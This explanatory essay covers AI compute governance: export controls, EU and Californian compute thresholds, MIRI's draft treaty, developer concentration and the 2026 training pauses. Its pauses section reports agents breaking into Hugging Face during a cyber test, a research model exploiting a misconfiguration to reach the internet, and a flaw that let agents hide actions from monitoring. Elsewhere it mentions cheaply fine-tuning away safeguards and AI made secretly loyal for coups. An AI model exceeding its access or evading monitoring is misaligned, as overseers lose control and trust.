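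In effect, the United States now licenses data centers in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit treats linked data centers as one, so an operator can't escape it by dividing a customer's work among them. Exporters have to keep records of how each data center checks its customers, including who owns them. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses, as shipments to about 40 other countries already did.

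A Chinese company could still do substantial training with the 750 chips it may rent. At the 30% utilization assumed earlier for the invented laboratory, they perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year. They could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in less than six months, but would need more than nine years for the 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI speculatively attributes to GPT-5. The limit would therefore hold back a company training frontier models much more than one content to follow.

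### Reporting duties in Europe and California

Export controls keep hardware away from some developers. A compute threshold lets developers train a model but places legal duties on them if the training uses more than a set amount of compute.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that providers can contest the presumption by showing that the model's abilities do not justify it. The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk without relying on the threshold.

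The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said about ten companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. A larger group got questions about copyright and training data. No fine or recall seems to have followed by early December.

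California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about those models. The largest developers must also assess "catastrophic risks", which Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems. No enforcement action under the law appears to be public.

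The invented laboratory's rental prices give a sense of what each threshold means, alongside two lines from a treaty that MIRI has drafted:

| Threshold | Training compute | Rental cost of such a run | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty, approval needed | 10²² FLOP | $23,000 | Proposal |
| MIRI's draft treaty, ban | 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.3 million | Proposal |
| EU, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | $23 million | In force, with enforcement since August |
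| California, duties for developers | 10²⁶ FLOP | $230 million | In force since January |
| US executive order of 2023, reporting | 10²⁶ FLOP | $230 million | Revoked |

### What a compute threshold misses

Compute is easy to quantify when it means chips in a building. A model's training compute is harder to establish, because developers often don't publish it, and it is an unreliable guide to what the model can do. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, little more than half the EU's threshold. If Epoch's speculative estimate is right, GPT-5 itself is below California's. (OpenAI would still be covered if a larger model, such as GPT-4.5, is above it.)

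A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model known to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. It projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators with a small staff would have to examine many models that were no longer near the frontier.

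*Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act states that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, but the right direction depends on the threshold's purpose. To catch every model as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP when the Act entered into force in August 2024, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, the lowest of the common estimates, it should now be about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. To catch only the leaders, it has to rise with the largest training runs. If those grow 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch's median scenario, it should now be about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 400 times the lower threshold.

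*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds another gap: the European, American and British thresholds all leave out inference. The paper cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list heavy use of inference as one way to build a frontier system below a training threshold. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if it reasons at length or tries many times. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, show how much performance can change without new training.

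*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting inference in any measure of compute used for regulation. This would be difficult because a training run is one large job, while inference consists of millions of small requests whose contents may be private. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. None was adequate against a capable government that ran the model itself.

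Distillation can keep a capable small model below a compute threshold, because the count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by treating smaller variants of a general-purpose model as general-purpose models too, but this only puts them in the Act's basic category and does not create a presumption of systemic risk.

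Later training can also add abilities with little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari's companion paper, estimates that adjusting a finished model for a new purpose, known as fine-tuning, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. DeepSeek turned V3 into its reasoning model R1 for about 5% of V3's training cost. California adds the compute used in such later training to the original total. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original compute, so an outsider who had made R1 from V3 would have stayed well below the threshold. Removing safeguards through fine-tuning can cost even less. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who did this to Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200.

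A single compute threshold can miss narrow models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. The 2023 US executive order therefore set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

Sastry and colleagues answer the efficiency argument well. As long as more compute brings more capability, the strongest general models will come from the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, and a government can regulate those companies even as earlier capabilities spread. This supports using a compute threshold to identify the leading companies, but a threshold does not help with a danger that begins at a fixed level of capability, because cheaper models will eventually reach that level.

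### Judging companies by their revenue

Some lawmakers have also started to consider company size. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report and places further duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same revenue threshold.

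There is a good case for a revenue test. Auditors already check revenue, while outsiders can only estimate training compute. A company can't avoid the test by moving compute from training to inference or by distilling a larger model. The test also spares start-ups the paperwork. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment that regulating companies instead of models also fits the risks better, because many of those risks depend on how a company runs its security and internal experiments.

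But revenue comes late. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT, when its revenue was far below $500 million. Z.ai and MiniMax were also far below that amount when they went public in 2026, and a company such as AMI Labs can raise a billion dollars before it has anything to sell. The first AGI project could likewise earn too little to meet the revenue test, especially if it discovers a new method and keeps it private. A test based on research spending would cover it sooner, and Ball and Ramakrishnan preferred one, but research spending is harder to check. Z.ai's published figure, for example, leaves out the equipment the company owns.

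### Limits of eight or sixteen chips

In 2000 Yudkowsky planned to rent a supercomputer without attracting attention, which he now wants governments to make impossible. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

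In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty based on the same premise. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Groups of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) could operate only in monitored facilities. People could keep using existing models. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took four or five times the permitted compute to train.

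To verify all this, police and intelligence agencies would look for chips that companies have already bought, using sales records, power use, whistleblowers and inspections. Officials would also track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the machines to check whether they were training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues want chips that can prove this on their own, but nobody has tamper-resistant versions yet. Sastry and colleagues had considered similar controls, including chips that stop working unless a regulator renews a digital license, and a system that starts large training runs only when several parties approve, much as some nuclear weapons require two people to unlock them. They called these ideas highly speculative.

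Scher and colleagues propose such low limits partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they consider setting a limit too high a far worse mistake than setting it too low. Models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP will also be more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, inspectors would have to lower a sixteen-chip limit to one chip after two and a half years to keep the same protection. After that they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues do not want this and doubt it is possible.

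Their solution is to restrict research on better methods as well, and to enforce this partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. One discovery could undo years of cautious limits. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. They also think a method unlike today's would probably need far less compute, so the treaty would fail if someone got such a method to work.

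The chip limit enforces some parts of the draft better than others. Sixteen H100s at 30% utilization would need more than six years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so someone cheating with that many chips could hardly break the ban. But the same chips would pass 10²² FLOP in 24 days, unmonitored. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to take about ten H100s for a couple of weeks, or a few days longer with eight. He concludes in *Foom & Doom 1* that knowing what every giant data center is running would be only marginally helpful, and if he is right, even MIRI's limits are too high.

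### Power, open research and time

Critics fear that compute controls would concentrate power, and Sastry and colleagues share some of this concern. A government that can cut off computing power can use that ability to suppress dissent, and large companies may persuade regulators to write rules that keep out competitors. Criminals could also hijack a remote off switch. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, collecting as little private information as possible, reviewing the rules regularly and adding procedural safeguards.

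Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a strong answer for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but other readers would be giving governments new powers over chips and researchers in return for protection against something they think unlikely. MIRI's plan may also conflict with the advice to leave small-scale computing alone. Sixteen H100s are well beyond the means of an ordinary household, but a university department or a small company could own them.

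The effect on open research depends on where the compute threshold is set. Few if any university groups could pay $230 million for a training run above California's threshold, and the state requires developers above it to publish information rather than get permission. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would stop anyone from training new open-weight models as large as those that researchers now study, and the restrictions on methods would cover work that needs hardly any compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea and want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible.

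Controls may also cause only a short delay. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join a halt that could last for decades. The treaty would have to withstand secret projects by its members, and Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to predict how well verification would work.

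### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used the time to better isolate its research machines and expand its monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the compute used for monitored inference. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training that summer.

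OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

These events support one part of the case for governing compute. The largest runs took place at a few companies, which could identify them, stop them and restart them within days or weeks. A regulator with the legal power to order a pause would have known which companies to contact, and pausing the work of ten thousand small groups would have been much harder.

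However, outsiders could not easily have checked whether the companies obeyed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The European Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

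The companies decided for themselves when to stop and when the problem was solved. Employees of AI companies called for tools to pace development, but the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September was voluntary and unenforceable in court. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a European Commission spokesman warned at a briefing in Brussels on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". OpenAI itself decided on the pauses that followed.

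The American government has been more willing to restrict Chinese companies than American ones, but it has hesitated to do even that. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. In November 2026, about two years after the investigation began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to the company. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

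## Who can still take part

Governments can aim their rules at a handful of companies because few others can pay for the largest training runs. Many more people do AI research, but most start from models somebody else trained.

### Four ways to take part

| | Rough cost | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Billions of dollars a year | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI |
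| Following a few months behind | From about $100 million a year in research compute | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax |
| Adapting or running a published model | From less than $100 to millions of dollars | Companies, universities, individuals |
| Contributing an idea | A salary and often only a few chips | Anyone who can get others to try it |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a university institute, gives ratings from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI (now SpaceXAI) 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Alibaba followed with 1,449 and DeepSeek with 1,424. If the ratings of two models differ by d points, the higher-rated one should win a vote with probability

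1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

Anthropic's model would therefore beat OpenAI's 53% of the time and DeepSeek's 61%. These gaps are small, but they reflect which answers voters prefer, and a trailing lab can do well on that measure while being much further behind on long research tasks.

SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock-market listing, that AI has "significant barriers to entry", including computing infrastructure, data and skilled staff. It expects physical infrastructure to matter more than models in deciding which companies win. SpaceX rents out data centers, so it has an interest in this view. Anthropic rents most of its hardware and still had the top rating in March, which suggests that a frontier developer must be able to pay for infrastructure but doesn't have to own it.

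Followers save money partly by learning from the leaders' models. Denain and Wu note Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a mid-range Claude model, the answers would have cost about $200,000. Even if they were ten times as long, they would have cost a tiny fraction of what MiniMax spends on research compute each year.

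Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these customers probably include other AI laboratories training on Claude's answers. Companies behind the frontier have less revenue to spend. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

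Adapting a published model can cost less than $20. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington, trained an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $17 at the invented laboratory's rental price. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The $17 covers only this last step, since Alibaba and Google had already paid to develop the two models it relied on.

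Very small groups can still contribute ideas. Tri Dao, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and his colleagues published FlashAttention in 2022. It reorders part of the transformer's arithmetic so that the chip fetches less data from memory, and developers around the world adopted it. But inventing a method doesn't give the inventor a say in how a large company uses it. The leading companies now publish little about training, so the inventor may never learn whether they use it.

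### How many people the laboratories employ

| Developer | Staff | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 4,500, with 8,000 planned by the end of 2026 | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | About 5,300 | September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Roughly 6,000, by press estimates | 2025 |
| SpaceX, including the former xAI | Over 22,000 | March 2026 |
| Z.ai | 883 | June 2025 |
| MiniMax | 385 | September 2025 |
| Moonshot | About 300, by press estimates | Early 2026 |
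| DeepSeek | Under 200, by press estimates | Early 2025 |

The dates matter because the American companies have grown so fast. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people during 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. In a staff profile, Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, put Anthropic at around 3,000 people in May 2026. thezvi takes the September figure of about 5,300 from the prospectus. Anthropic would have had to add some 500 people a month between May and September, so the May figure may already have been out of date.

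OpenAI's staffing figures come from the *Financial Times*, which cited two unnamed people. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Most of the new staff will work in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* adds that some will be specialists in "technical ambassadorship", who help business customers use OpenAI's tools.

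A company's total staff is a poor guide to the size of its research team. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in late 2025 that the core research group had about 500 people. Researchers depend on engineers who keep the chips running, people who prepare data and people who test models. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 listed more than 3,000 contributors, though many probably spent only a small part of their time on the model. At Z.ai and MiniMax, about three-quarters of the staff worked in research and development, according to their prospectuses.

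SpaceX's total is largely people who build rockets and satellites, and the company does not count AI staff separately in its description of its workforce. Before the merger, many of xAI's workers were data annotators, who write and grade examples for the model to learn from. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had about 1,500 of them and was laying off 500.

Few people at any of these companies work mainly on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Her estimate is rough, and the number depends on whether an engineer who secures a training cluster counts as safety staff.

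### Small teams with large budgets

Six months after it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI had only 375 employees. That was about six times as many as the sixty programmers Turing imagined, but far fewer than the industry Yudkowsky wanted to start in 2000 would have needed. OpenAI could build GPT-4 because Microsoft supplied hardware that Cottier and colleagues valued at $800 million.

Some newer companies have even fewer employees relative to their funding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build superintelligence without selling products along the way. By April 2025 it had raised $3 billion, or about $150 million for each of its roughly 20 employees. Later that year, Sutskever argued that his company was closer to its larger rivals in research computing than in total budget, because they spend much of their money on serving customers and on product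 staff. He pointed out that AlexNet had needed only two graphics chips and the original transformer no more than 64.

Sutskever is right that a rival's total budget exaggerates the gap. But Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would last three months at the rate Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use alone in the first half of 2026. At MiniMax's rate, it could last for decades. Whether the money is enough depends on how many large experiments Sutskever's ideas require, and by the end of 2025 his company had released no model that would help outsiders judge.

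A small team also loses more when one person leaves. Daniel Gross, who ran Safe Superintelligence, moved to Meta in mid-2025. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025, but by January 2026 three of its co-founders had left for Meta or OpenAI. Larger developers lose founders too. A shareholder group complained that SpaceX's filing did not mention the departure of xAI's co-founders after the February 2026 merger, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

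DeepSeek is the best example of a small team that caught up quickly. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which had already bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, so DeepSeek began with hardware that most start-ups would have needed investors to pay for. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had servers worth about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek did not confirm this, and the estimate far exceeds the value of the 2,048 chips it reported using for V3. Either way, hardware was a large expense for a company with fewer than 200 people.

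The spending of MiniMax and Z.ai shows roughly what a company needs to follow the leaders. In a year, MiniMax spent about $370,000 per employee on research compute and Z.ai about $240,000, although the spending periods do not quite match the dates of the headcounts. The few million dollars that early writers imagined would not have covered either company's research compute.

The early expectation of a small team has held up much better than the expectation of a small budget. A few hundred people built GPT-4, and a team that size can still build models close to the frontier. No group of a few dozen is known to have trained a frontier model, but several have the money to try. Investors will now give a small team billions of dollars if they trust the people in it, which Yudkowsky did not expect when he budgeted $100,000 to start.

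### Universities and public computers

Universities have mostly stopped training the largest models. The Stanford index's 2025 edition reported that nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry, up from 60% a year earlier. The index relies on Epoch AI's judgment of which models are notable, so the share depends partly on Epoch's criteria. It also leaves out university groups that publish a method or a test instead of a model.

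Governments have tried to narrow the gap by giving researchers access to computers:

- In the United States, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource since 2024, which gives researchers time on machines that government agencies and companies contribute. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a machine called Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, with a planned 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.
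- The European Union and Germany paid for JUPITER, which opened in Jülich in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. The European Commission also planned up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.
- Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in July 2025, with 5,448 GH200 chips, at a cost of £225 million.

A GH200 computes about as fast as an H100. At the hypothetical laboratory's utilization, JUPITER could match Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute in about fifteen weeks, and Isambard-AI could do so in about fifteen months. Either machine would be unavailable to its other users during that time, and the final training run would be only a small part of the work. A gigawatt data center full of GB200 racks has about fifty times JUPITER's computing power.

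Switzerland has shown that a public supercomputer can train a large model when one project gets a large share of the machine. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula 6ND (6 × parameters × tokens), the training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5. But Apertus was well behind the leading open-weight models of its time, while Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5.

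The Swiss team had other aims, including documenting the whole training process, supporting over 1,000 languages and respecting the wishes of website owners who had opted out of AI training. Even so, the comparison suggests that universities lack more than time on a large computer, since Moonshot had also paid for the experiments that taught its researchers how to use one.

Public access also depends on the country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the paper's dataset in March 2025, and China 15%, although the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total. Researchers at Oxford University found specialized AI data centers from the large cloud providers in only 32 countries. A country that hosts such a site may have little control over it. Data centers in Malaysia, for example, now depend on American licenses for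 their advanced chips.

### Do AI agents shrink the team?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 of its agents were running at once, nearly six per employee. Anthropic measured this itself and used its own models to rate the work, shortly before it offered shares to the public.

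Some of the supporting evidence comes from public tests such as CORE-Bench, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites. In this test, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models scored about 20% in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is useful to a research team, but someone still has to decide which new experiment is worth running.

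Anthropic's coding figures are even more striking. According to Mint, Claude wrote 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. This does not make research 45 times as fast. If a share p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, Amdahl's law gives the overall gain:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

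If writing code is half of a researcher's work, doing it 45 times as fast makes the whole job 1.96 times as fast, and even infinitely fast coding would only double the job's speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Counting lines of code may also exaggerate the gain, since an agent can write a long program where a person would have written a short one.

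So far Anthropic has kept hiring as its agents have taken over more of the coding. It had about 5,300 employees in September, compared with 300 at the end of 2023. Its revenue over the past twelve months, divided by its number of employees, still rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. Estimates based on the current rate of revenue are higher. Epoch AI's was about $14 million per employee in May, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four comes to about $13 million. Revenue per employee doesn't measure how many researchers the agents replaced, because it depends on how much customers buy, and a large part of what they pay covers compute.

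A team that replaced its staff with agents would still need a large budget. An eight-chip server running a model the size of Kimi K2.6 can support about thirty agents with long contexts, so 30,000 agents need about 1,000 servers. At the prices used earlier, these would cost $300 million to buy or $105 million to $210 million a year to rent. Anthropic's models may well need more servers, and the agents' own training experiments would need additional chips.

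The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Such a company would look much like the private team Yudkowsky planned after 2000, but its self-improving program would come after billions of dollars of research, whereas his was meant to make that spending unnecessary. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that AI-accelerated research could make models more capable faster than it can develop safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

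Outsiders can use coding agents too. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. A university group can use it to write, in an afternoon, experiments that once took weeks. The group still has to find chips to run them on, so faster programming may most help the groups with the most hardware.

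### The dispute over concentration

People who worry about a race to build AGI often see an advantage in having few competitors. If every developer independently has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement to slow down, the chance that all of them keep it is 77% with five developers but only 8% with fifty. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a similar conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a more careful model in which each team can gain speed by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking fewer precautions improves a team's chances of winning more than skill does.

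Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company alone would mainly change who leads. It proposes that several laboratories in several countries slow down together and verify that the others are doing so. Anthropic commits in its prospectus to admitting outside evaluators, thezvi notes, but makes the rest of its plan to pace development depend on the whole industry. A joint slowdown is easier to arrange among four or five companies than among hundreds, but it would have to include the Chinese laboratories that follow close behind.

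The opposing worry is what a few companies could do with AGI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could help a small group seize power, for example by replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse illegal orders. They also warned that a company's leaders might secretly make its AI systems loyal to themselves, or keep the most powerful ones for their own use.

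Control of these companies is already concentrated. According to Mint, Anthropic's seven founders own one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and any four of them can decide how to use it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, but thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Employees have been a check on the people who run these companies, though not always in the way outsiders wanted. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The staff defeated the nonprofit board meant to oversee the company, but they also showed that its directors could not run it without them. Directors with 30,000 AI agents and a hundred employees would have much less to fear from a walkout.

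Having more developers does not guarantee more scrutiny. Fifty secretive companies could be harder to inspect than five, and a small laboratory with no product may reveal less than a large one that has to file accounts. Open-weight models help because universities can examine them without permission, but they are a few months behind the most capable models.

Even if only a few companies build frontier models, many more people could also take part by inspecting them. A government could let five companies train such models and require them to give access to dozens of outside research groups, which would not need a gigawatt data center. Outside the EU, independent evaluators still depend largely on invitations from the companies, which can therefore choose whom to let in and what to show them.
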